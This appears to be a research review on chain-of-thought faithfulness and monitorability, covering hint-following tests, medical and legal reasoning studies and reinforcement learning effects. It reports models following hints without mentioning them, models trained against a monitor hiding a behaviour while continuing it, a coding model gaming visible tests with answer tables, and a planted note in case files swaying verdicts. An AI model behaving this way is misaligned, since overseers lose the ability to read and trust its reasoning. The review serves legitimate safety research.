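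To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judge models classified 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's responses as acknowledging the hint, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The entropy and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the divergence measure of necessity ranked the DeepSeek model higher. Because the test included only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would have a 50% chance of getting the order right.

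A strong direct effect of the prompt suggests that the answer bypassed the chain, and detecting this doesn't require guessing the shortcut. But a chain can meet all three conditions and still omit something that influenced the answer. When the partner's remark tilts the sentence about insurance, the chain settles the answer, the prompt adds nothing once the chain is complete, and changing the chain changes the answer, yet the chain never mentions the remark. The measure cannot detect this omission because the remark affects the answer through the chain. Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests. They also use the same idea to change how models learn, which a later section covers.

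### Reasoning that a model has to write down

In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had mostly found unfaithful chains on tasks the model could do without one. On such tasks, the model may write the chain to rationalise an answer it has already reached. When a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to do the computation in the chain, where they argued a monitor can read it.

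Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with Emmons and Jenner among the authors, explain why. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Results from the later layers can return to the earlier ones only as written tokens. A sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. The argument needs four premises:

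- The model cannot carry out a long series of steps without writing some of them down.
- The task requires such a series.
- The model writes in words that have their ordinary meaning.
- What the reader wants to know is part of what the model has to write.

Whether a model has to write its steps down depends on its design. The model that Cui and Ye studied, for example, revised its answers without writing any text. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written steps as models become able to do more within their layers.

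Many of the behaviours that matter don't need a long series of steps. Deferring to a partner, for example, takes almost no computation, though interpreting a complicated clause might take more. Korbak and colleagues similarly concede that a model could take some dangerous actions without much reasoning.

The words in a chain of thought may also stop meaning what they appear to mean. Korbak and colleagues consider this unlikely by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. They warn that large amounts of outcome-based reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which was a mild case because a bilingual reader could still follow it.

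The weakest premise is that the text must contain what the reader wants to know. Bürger and colleagues tested it by giving Qwen3-8B a diagnosis task with ten thyroid conditions and selecting cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a chain. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never used either as a reason. Rationalisation cannot explain these omissions, because the model could rarely have reached the right answer before it wrote the chain.

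The model might have needed the chain and still added the patient's sex separately at the end. To check, Bürger and colleagues took chains that the model had written without the fact and kept them fixed. They then inserted the fact into the question at the point where the model had settled on an answer. The average effect was only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come through changes to the chain. The partner's remark and the sentence about insurance showed the same pattern.

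They conclude that it isn't enough to ask whether a chain is necessary, and distinguish four levels of necessity:

| Level | What the model needs the chain for | The partner's remark, as an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could have answered at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The clause needs written analysis, but the remark could affect the answer separately |
| 2 | Processing the fact in question | The remark affects the answer by tilting the written analysis |
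| 3 | Several consecutive steps mainly about that fact | The model has to work out what the partner's view implies |

The failures that Bürger and colleagues found reach level 2. Emmons and colleagues found nearly perfect monitorability in experiments that Bürger's group thinks very probably reached level 3. Bürger's group suggests that chains become monitorable at that level if the reasoning about the fact is long enough, but they haven't tested this. Their results come from models with at most 31 billion parameters and from harmless facts, not from attempts to conceal something.

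Results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fit this narrower version of the argument. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. METR argues that a chain can inform a reader even if it would fail a strict test of faithfulness. Suppose the associate's prompt contains the partner's rule that a cap is acceptable if it exceeds 150% of the yearly fees, and the model has to calculate the fees from a price list. Its chain will probably contain the calculation, so a reader can see that the model applied the partner's rule, even if the model never acknowledges deferring to the partner.

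This is a good reason not to discard chains of thought just because models hide simple hints. It is less reassuring about the partner's bare opinion, which requires no calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg also show why a helpful explanation need not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the wrong answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

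### Why the tests disagree

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no measure of faithfulness can serve as the standard for judging the others when nobody knows what reasoning the model actually used. Each test measures a proxy, and the proxies can give different results on the same cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two tests. Their puzzles consist of invented facts that a model has to look up in sequence, so changing one intermediate result leads to a known new answer. In one test they changed the written result. In the other, called activation patching, they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at that point with those from a run in which the result was different.

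For Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and patching did so in 76.9%. Among matched cases, the answer changed only with the text edit in 111 and only with patching in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the stated steps matter. This is possible, but part of the gap may come from errors in patching. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer in only 83% of cases, so the method probably misses some real dependence.

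The studies also found different effects of difficulty. In Jia and Mu's experiment, answers depended more on the reasoning as tasks got harder. With patching, the rate for Qwen3-4B hardly changed between two and six look-ups, while for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 68.4% to 29.7%. The tasks, models and methods all differ, so it is hard to tell which explains the contrast.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) predicted that a model's final answer would depend on the reasoning steps where the probability of that answer jumped, but cutting the chain at those steps did less harm than cutting it at random ones. A jump in the model's confidence at one step therefore doesn't show that the step caused it.

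None of these tests shows the model's whole computation. Tests that add hints or edit questions compare inputs with outputs. Tests that edit the chain show what the model does with text that someone else has altered. Patching can show that replacing certain activations inside the model changes the answer, but not how the model used them in the original run. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a search for counterexamples will always find some. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and tasks, instead of whether it is faithful.

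That still requires a way to check the measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two attempts. In one, experts label chains as faithful or unfaithful, which is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people cannot see the process they are judging. In the other, researchers construct tasks whose outputs show which intermediate computations must have taken place. The second method is more convincing, but it suits puzzles better than the £50,000 cap, because a model can reach the answer "valid" in many ways.

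## Whether medical and legal reasoning is faithful

A doctor or lawyer who reads a model's reasoning wants to know whether the facts and rules it cites determined the answer. In 2026 several groups tested this on medical and legal questions, mostly by changing the case and asking the model again. Many of the striking figures they report are weaker evidence than they look, because changing a case does not always change the correct answer. The clearest evidence of unfaithful medical explanations comes from the older test of planting a hint.

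### Changing the patient

The largest study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four medical question sets and collected about 364,000 responses. Nine of the models were open, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and four of those nine were specialised in medicine. Two more, HuatuoGPT-o1 and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason at length. The other three were closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

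On a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The software then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. The model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", reasoned about the acute illness and chose acetazolamide again.

Other edits changed the patient's age or sex, or turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever". After each edit, the researchers checked whether the new chain of thought mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The third column of figures below gives the share of edits with neither effect, which they call the chain-decoupling rate.

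| Model | Mentioned, same answer | Mentioned, new answer | Not mentioned, same answer | Not mentioned, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 open models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.2% | 2.4% | 72.1% | 11.3% |

These rates come from 10,615 edits (965 per model), not all 364,000 responses. Mentions of the new detail in each chain were identified with a simple word search, and about half of those checked by hand were spurious. When a language model judged by meaning instead, the overall rate was almost the same, at 74.3%, but HuatuoGPT-o1's fell to 70.9%.

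A high decoupling rate shows that the chain often failed to follow the question, not that the answer bypassed the chain. Llama's reasoning about acute mountain sickness fits its answer. If the model overlooked the word "chronic", its chain faithfully records that mistake, and a doctor who read it could catch the error. Acetazolamide is also used to treat chronic mountain sickness, so it is probably still the best of the four options.

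Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and Xu and colleagues report that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. That figure includes questions that one or both clinicians called ambiguous. They agreed that the answer definitely hadn't changed in only 60.4%. In about a quarter of the sample, the edit added an irrelevant detail, such as a cousin's recent trip abroad, which nobody expected to change the answer. Still, the clinicians found few cases where the model clearly should have answered differently.

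The argument for decoupling therefore depends on the chain not mentioning the edit, but that omission isn't a flaw if the edit made no difference. Roughly 60% of the edits changed age or sex, judging by how often the software could make each kind of edit. Such changes can be irrelevant to treatment, as with a sprained ankle, which is treated in much the same way in men and women.

The last column of the table is more worrying, because there the edit changed the answer and the chain didn't mention it. Across the 11 models, the chain mentioned the new detail in only about 15% of the cases in which the answer changed. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 did little better, at 17%. Its decoupling rate is low mainly because its answers changed more often, usually with no mention of the edit. (Some of these chains may have responded in another way. If a patient no longer has a fever, the chain can simply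 stop citing fever.)

### Damaging the chain, or leaving it out

Xu and colleagues also edited the chain of thought without changing the question. They cut the chain short, deleted a step, swapped two steps, changed a number or inserted an irrelevant note, then had the model continue. Average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points in 11 of the 14 models, and HuatuoGPT-o1 became 1.2 points more accurate.

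Most of these edits were mild. A model that loses half of its chain can write the missing half again because it still has the question. The number edits shifted a randomly chosen number by at most seven, and that number could apparently be just a step label, such as the "2" in "Step 2". None of the edits replaced a clinical finding with its opposite.

Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. Mistral 7B gave a different answer after 30% of the cuts and 22% of the deletions, yet its average accuracy after chain edits was 1.7 points higher than before the edits. Its answers depended partly on the chain, but the chain wasn't making them more accurate. The evidence for decorative reasoning is stronger for Qwen2.5-14B, which changed its answer after 17% of the cuts but after at most 5% of the other chain edits.

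In a third test, the nine open models without special training in reasoning answered with no chain. The median model did 0.4 points better this way, and Llama 3.1 8B did 12.1 points better. These models evidently didn't need a chain for these questions, so it isn't surprising that damaging the chain did little harm. The result is much weaker evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

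The models may also have seen some of the questions in training. When the researchers reordered the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 38.5%. This suggests that it had partly memorised which letter was right, though a drop this large could also come from a scoring error. The researchers stored the closed models' answers but not their chains of thought, so they couldn't calculate a decoupling rate for the most capable models in the study.

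Xu and colleagues conclude that the chains of thought are largely decorative, but they don't claim to have shown that they are unfaithful. "Decorative" seems a fair description of the stronger open models' chains on exam questions. When Xu and colleagues told two models that the answer must follow from the written reasoning, it made almost no difference.

### Removing the facts a model cites

Another approach tests the reasons the model gives. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 medical exam questions and give up to five reasons for each answer, each with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed after 10% to 12% of the removals.

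This is the source of a claim that only about 10% of the steps in medical chains of thought are causal. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites it for that claim and describes the test as redacting reasoning steps, but the software redacted the question, not the reasoning.

The distinction matters in one of the paper's examples, a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and large bubbles containing microbes in his white blood cells. These findings point to Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. When the software blacks out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of them. Even if the software had removed every mention of the infections, the hair and the blood cells would still point to the same disease. A doctor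 who had used all three findings would give the same diagnosis without one of them, and this test would count that finding as not causal.

The facts that the models cited helped them on balance, although Afolabi and colleagues also take the effect of removing quotations as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. They report that a removal was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. For ChatGPT-5, the rates were 31% and 5%. But the model had 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones, so an average removal spoiled about 4.6 answers and corrected about 2.5. By the same calculation, removals also did more harm than good for the other two models.

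Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 exam questions. Each model listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers removed these concepts from the question one at a time. The answer changed after 23.3% of the removals overall, 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. The researchers call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut, then justify them with plausible medical language.

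A simpler explanation is that wrong answers are less stable. The score doesn't subtract the changes that would happen if the model answered the same question again. If a model gives its most common answer in seven runs out of ten, two runs of the identical question will disagree at least 42% of the time. This model would score at least 0.42 even if the removals had no effect, while a model that always repeated itself would score zero. Bolla and colleagues did find that models with more consistent answers scored lower (the correlation was −0.47), but they interpreted this as a warning about consistent models.

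Their worked example also looks more like a sign that the model's answers are unstable than that they depend on the concepts tested. GPT-4o-mini assessed a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the test counted "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among the concepts that drove its answer. The paper's summary of the case contains neither term, though one answer option refers to low parathyroid hormone, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. The model also changed its answer after one of three rewordings meant to preserve the meaning.

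The study also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Bolla and colleagues warn that agreement between models can therefore hide different reasoning. But the concepts a single model cited overlapped by only about 3% to 14% between runs, so much of the difference between models may be due to wording and chance.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

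The hint experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* is more convincing because the researchers knew exactly what they had added. They appended a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions and asked for an answer with a brief explanation. They then searched for phrases about the hint to count how many explanations mentioned relying on it. The table gives the results for wrong hints.

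| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The hint must have caused most of these wrong answers, since the models had got nearly all of the questions right without it. Yet ChatGPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for their answers and did not mention the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it just as often in those cases. When the hint was correct, the three models got 99% to 100% of the questions right, and none of their explanations mentioned it. The search could have missed some subtle acknowledgements, but hardly enough to change the result.

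However, the explanations were only two to four sentences long. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in hidden text before they answer, and that text may have mentioned the hint. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the explanation a patient or doctor reads, but weaker evidence about the full chain of thought. All three models are also more than a year old.

Afolabi and colleagues also had five doctors and ten lay people rate the three models' replies to 30 posts from an online medical forum. The doctors gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The lay readers' ratings for ease of understanding were in the opposite order, with Gemini highest at 4.20. Among ChatGPT-5's replies, those that doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to follow.

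The doctors rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, although the paper presents their ratings as an assessment of faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't judge faithfulness just by reading. Jiang and colleagues similarly point out that when a benchmark compares a model's reasoning with an expert's, a match doesn't show that the written steps caused the answer. A model that took the right diagnosis from a hint could write a textbook argument for it and get full marks. The Korean issue trees described earlier are useful for training but have the same limit.

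Researchers can also mistake robustness for faithfulness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests whether models can identify a realistic change that would justify a different diagnosis, and whether a demographic description of the patient affects the models' answers. The paper states that neither result measures causal faithfulness.

### Swapping the law

A model may cite a legal rule in its reasoning without relying on it, and a reader could easily miss this. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested for this in seven open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters by keeping the facts the same and changing the law. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. The model must decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits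 torture and inhuman treatment.

The test used real human rights cases, US Supreme Court opinions and confidentiality agreements, generally with 30 cases per model. The task for the Supreme Court opinions was to determine whether the case belonged to a given area of law. For the agreements, it was to determine whether the contract contained a given obligation.

When told to name the authority they relied on, the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of responses. When the law changed, their verdicts changed with it in 30.0% to 76.7% of the court cases and 43.3% to 50.0% of the agreements. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it.

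The right verdict changed in only 12 of the 30 contracts (40%), so a perfect model would have changed its verdict less often than these models did. In those 12 contracts, the models changed their verdict 50.0% to 66.7% of the time, so roughly half of all their changes must have come in contracts where the right verdict stayed the same.

Even in those 12 contracts, an unchanged verdict shows only that the model got one of the two questions wrong. It may have ignored the clause it named, or it may have read the clause and misunderstood it. Similarly, a model that wrongly decides that reading the letters amounts to inhuman treatment may have faithfully described its bad argument.

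The study includes the kind of control that the concept-removal test lacked. For Articles 8 and 3, rewording the question without changing the law altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, while changing the article altered 31.0% to 58.6%. The models were therefore responding, at least in part, to more than the wording.

In a separate test on US precedents, the researchers replaced the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and asked the model to choose the right summary of what the court had decided. The model's choice changed in at most 21.7% of the excerpts. As Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge, the rest of the excerpt may have been enough to choose the right summary, and a lawyer could often choose it without the name too.

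One of the seven models, LegalΔ, was trained with a reward favouring reasoning that made it more confident in the correct answer. Its verdicts depended on the authority no more than those of the general models overall. The researchers had to reconstruct LegalΔ from partial published weights, so this result is weak evidence about the training method.

Sadhu and colleagues also planted a note in the human rights cases that told the model to find a violation. The note changed the verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases, and it had more effect than the change of article in just one of five models. The researchers instead compare the effect of changing the article with how often the verdict matched the note, which was 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. That rate is much higher because it includes the many cases where the model would have found a violation anyway. A model that obeys a note hidden in a case file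 is still a serious security problem. To test faithfulness, the researchers would also have to check whether the model's reasoning mentions following the note.

Editing the facts of a case is a cleaner test in criminal law, because the law often determines which way the judgment should change. *JPO* reports a test on 500 edited criminal cases that counted how often the cited article, the charge or the sentence changed in the legally expected direction. The rate was 43% for the original 7-billion-parameter model, 61% after supervised fine-tuning and 83% after reinforcement learning. The paper presents this as evidence that the reasoning drives the prediction.

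The improvement is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning is faithful. The model can see the edited facts directly, so it could change the sentence without using its written reasoning. The same experiments also raise a concern about that reasoning. The model that wrote the training explanations had already seen the court's judgment, and in early trials it argued backwards from the result, so the researchers had to constrain its instructions to make it argue from the facts.

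### Tests for longer work

A better test would change an intermediate result whose effect on the answer is known, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did in their puzzles. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from an intermediate result, such as a list of marks. Sadhu and colleagues report that models in that study often failed to update their answers after such changes.

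The apixaban rule would suit this design. If the model has written that an 82-year-old weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.6, the experimenter could change those values in the chain to 75 kg and 0.9. A model that relies on its chain should then recommend the full dose, unless it corrects the altered values.

Tests on realistic professional work are scarce. In their review of ways to evaluate clinical reasoning, revised in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study, by Afolabi's group, that removed evidence to test causal dependence, and none that did so for free-text reasoning over a patient's records. Their search wasn't systematic and missed the studies by Xu's and Bolla's groups, but those also used multiple-choice questions. The thyroid cases described in the previous section came from a choice of ten conditions.

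There are also few studies of whether legal reasoning is faithful. Sadhu and colleagues mention a study called FACET, which changes the facts of US tort cases and checks whether models revise their account of which factors mattered. Another study they mention uses formal logic to check whether the written reasoning entails the answer, which tests consistency rather than faithfulness.

Longer tasks are harder to test because one change can affect everything the agent does next. Suppose an experimenter deletes spironolactone from the medication list in the lisinopril case. The agent may no longer look for a potassium test or ask the patient about one, so its final note will differ for several reasons. The experimenter would have to run both versions many times to measure the ordinary variation between runs, and need a reliable way to decide whether two differently worded notes recommend the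 same thing.

The exam results can't fill this gap, and they could overstate or understate how faithful an agent's reasoning is. An agent combining a medication list, a blood test and a patient's reply may depend on its written notes far more than a model recalling which drug prevents mountain sickness. The agent also sees many more remarks, old diagnoses and colleagues' opinions that could sway its recommendation without appearing in its reasoning.

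## What reinforcement learning does to faithfulness

Outcome-based reinforcement learning bases the reward only on the answer, so it keeps a chain of thought faithful only where that helps the model get the answer right. It does not directly train a model to mention a remark that swayed its recommendation.

Suppose a model trains on contract questions like the one about the £50,000 cap, each with a senior partner's opinion attached. The model's own analysis is right 70% of the time, and the partner is right 90% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, deferring to the partner raises the average reward from 0.7 to 0.9. A rollout that discloses the deference gets the same reward and advantage as one that justifies the same answer by bargaining power. Training therefore teaches the model to defer, but not whether to disclose this in its chain of thought.

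The limitation defence is different because the model has to work through several dates. If its chain of thought gives the wrong year for the finance director's letter, the answer will usually be wrong too, and training will make that chain less likely.

Other rewards can push the model to leave things out of its chain of thought. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter chains. Another model rated the chains on whether they were readable and contained all the reasoning behind the output. On hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 over 200 training steps. A remark about the partner uses tokens without improving the answer, so a length penalty would discourage it.

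### What happens to the chain as accuracy rises

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with outcome rewards and tracked how often it acknowledged the hints it used. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on a harder set. The early rise shows that outcome training doesn't always make chains of thought less faithful. But the model is now old, and later experiments with small open models are less encouraging.

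In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on questions about counting and spatial relations. Nearly all the reward was for the right answer. Accuracy generally rose during training, but the chain of thought agreed with the answer less and less often. For example, a model might argue that the left side of a bus faces the camera and then correctly answer "right".

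Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this tests consistency, not faithfulness in the stricter sense, but a chain that contradicts the answer fails both.

Their tests of five published models, all trained to reason by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, suggest why the drift happened. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, accuracy on five sets of questions never fell by more than 2.3 points, and one model's accuracy on one set rose by 6.2 points. If a model can answer just as well without its chain of thought, an outcome reward does little to keep the chain and the answer in agreement.

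The result may not carry over to stronger models, since four closed models from OpenAI and Google were much more consistent on the same tests. Zhao and colleagues also warn that results varied widely between training runs, sometimes more than between the datasets they compared.

Jia and colleagues found a similar drift in a text model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. When the model followed a hint, it acknowledged the hint less often as ordinary outcome training went on. Training had never rewarded the model for using or concealing hints, so the loss of transparency was a side effect of learning maths.

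A chain can also get better while the model comes to depend on it less. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) examines whether agents improve by reasoning better or by choosing better actions without the reasoning. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects for models that rate image quality. The reward depended on how well the models' scores matched human ratings. After training, the researchers gave each model a chain that the other version had written for the same image, or a chain about a different image. The table gives the correlation with human ratings on images like those used in training.

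| Model giving the score | With its own chain | With the other version's chain | With a chain about another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 7B after training | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 32B before training | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| 32B after training | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote much better chains than the untrained one, and giving those chains to the untrained model raised its correlation from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained model scored almost as well with the untrained model's chains, and only slightly worse with a description of the wrong image. The larger model still depended considerably on its chain.

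Li and colleagues reasonably interpret this as weaker reliance on explicit reasoning, but another of their tests complicates that interpretation. When they replaced the chain with meaningless filler, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than with its own chain, so it had never needed the chain's content. A false description could still override the image, and training made that less likely. A radiologist would welcome a model that ignores a description of the wrong X-ray, but would also have less reason to treat the model's description of the right X-ray as the basis for its conclusion.

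### Frontier models, and why OpenAI hides the chain from its graders

Evidence on the most capable models comes largely from their developers. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models did not materially reduce monitorability, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. This makes the results from small models somewhat less worrying. Those results may be due more to tasks that hardly need a chain of thought than to reinforcement learning in general.

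However, the reassuring finding from 2025 no longer represents all frontier models. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability. Reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the cause, because developers may change a model's size, design and training data at the same time.

OpenAI keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during training. Suppose a grader could read the contract model's chains and deducted points whenever they showed the model deferring to the partner. The model could avoid the deduction by forming its own view or by deferring without showing it in the chain, and the second is easier to learn. In experiments, training against a monitor has taught models to hide a behaviour in their reasoning while continuing it.

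Hiding the chain from the grader removes this direct pressure, but an outcome reward still doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is faithful. Hiding it also rules out many of the process rewards described earlier, such as the validity score in Unilaw-R1 or the medical links in MedCEG, because a model has to read the reasoning to compute them. Those rewards are less risky than a penalty for admissions, since they mostly give credit for sound content, but they still train the text that a doctor or lawyer would later want to use as evidence.

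### Changing how the model learns from the reward

Jia and colleagues tried to make chains more faithful without grading them. They kept GRPO's rollouts, rewards and advantages and changed only the update, the step that adjusts the model's parameters. In an ordinary update, every position in the text contributes, so the model can learn to carry information straight from the prompt to the answer. Their best method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the chain contribute directly. Two other methods block the path from prompt to answer during the update, and a fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt so that the answer can't depend on it too closely.

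They first trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems with a hint such as "A Stanford professor guessed 42", which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned the hinted number in its chain of thought. All four methods made it mention the number much more often. With CoT Gradient, it also got considerably more answers right when the hint was wrong.

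The count of mentions is a generous measure because it includes every chain that contains the hinted number. A model that solves the problem correctly will write that number whenever the hint is right, and a model that follows a wrong hint may write it only as its own answer. Jia and colleagues got better evidence by changing the number in either the prompt or the chain. After ordinary training, the answer depended mostly on the number in the prompt, but after training with CoT Gradient or either of the two blocking methods, the number in the chain mattered about as much or more.

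Another experiment tested whether the methods would expose cheating. Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It soon passed nearly all of them but only about 32% of the hidden tests, because it often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of fixing the program. After ordinary training, its chains of thought almost never showed this cheating. CoT Gradient and two other methods made the chains show it much more often, though the model kept cheating.

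The maths experiment is the most promising because neither version of the model had seen hints in training. In the test, both versions followed wrong hints about equally often and solved problems without hints equally well. But the rate at which the model explicitly acknowledged hints fell during ordinary training, while it stayed stable with CoT Gradient. This benefit has so far been shown only in a 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of hint.

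### Two opposite rewards for depending on the chain

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward a model for reasoning that other models can follow. Their method, REMUL, calls the model in training the speaker. It cuts the speaker's chain of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines, and three listener models each continue from every cut to an answer. The reward is the number of these nine continuations that end with the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

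This reward alone made the speaker less accurate. Adding a reward for correct answers worked badly because the two rewards interfered. The full method therefore uses the listeners for reinforcement learning, then teaches correctness by supervised fine-tuning on only the final answers, not the chain.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems. The second column of figures shows how often the model credited a hint when its answer changed after the hint. The last column shows how much the answers were affected by mistakes inserted into the chain, and higher values mean the answers depended more on the chain.

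| Training | Accuracy | Hint credited | Effect of inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.697 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.680 |
| Reward from listeners | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.739 |
| Both rewards together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.697 |
| Reward for crediting hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.728 |

Training for correct answers again made the chains slightly less faithful. REMUL modestly improved all three figures over the untrained model. The reward for crediting hints greatly improved the measure it targeted, but the answers depended less on the chain than in the untrained model, so the model had mainly learned to mention hints.

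A speaker could in principle get the listeners to agree with it by stating its answer in the first few lines. The trained model needed more of its chain, on average, before it could answer correctly, so this doesn't seem to have happened on the whole. A harder problem is that the listeners also see the question. If the associate's message includes the partner's opinion, the listeners may defer to it too. They would then reach the speaker's answer, and the speaker would earn the full reward without mentioning the partner.

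Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried almost the opposite reward. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. A clinical assistant faces a similar choice when it considers whether to flag a concern. The reward is

R = correct × (1 + 0.3 × D)

where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if cutting the chain short would have changed the decision. A right decision that depends on the rest of the chain therefore earns 1.3, and any other right decision earns 1.

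The bonus did not work. On a score that weighs both kinds of decision equally, the model reached 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training with a reward for correct decisions alone, and 0.549 after training with the bonus. These differences are no larger than those between repeated runs of the same training. More importantly, the model did not come to depend more on its reasoning, which was the purpose of the bonus.

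Mendi and Bent think the bonus measured the wrong thing, because the model could earn it by depending on the presence of a chain, whatever the chain contained. Cutting the chain changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more. Qwen3-8B speaks at nearly every opportunity when it can't reason first, so any disruption of its reasoning makes it more likely to speak.

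Another flaw in the formula is that its bonus goes to chains that head for the wrong decision and correct course later. There are only two possible decisions, so if cutting a chain short changes a right decision, the decision at the cut must have been wrong. REMUL's reward is also meant to encourage faithful reasoning, but it would be low for such a chain, because listeners who continued from the early part might never reach the right decision.

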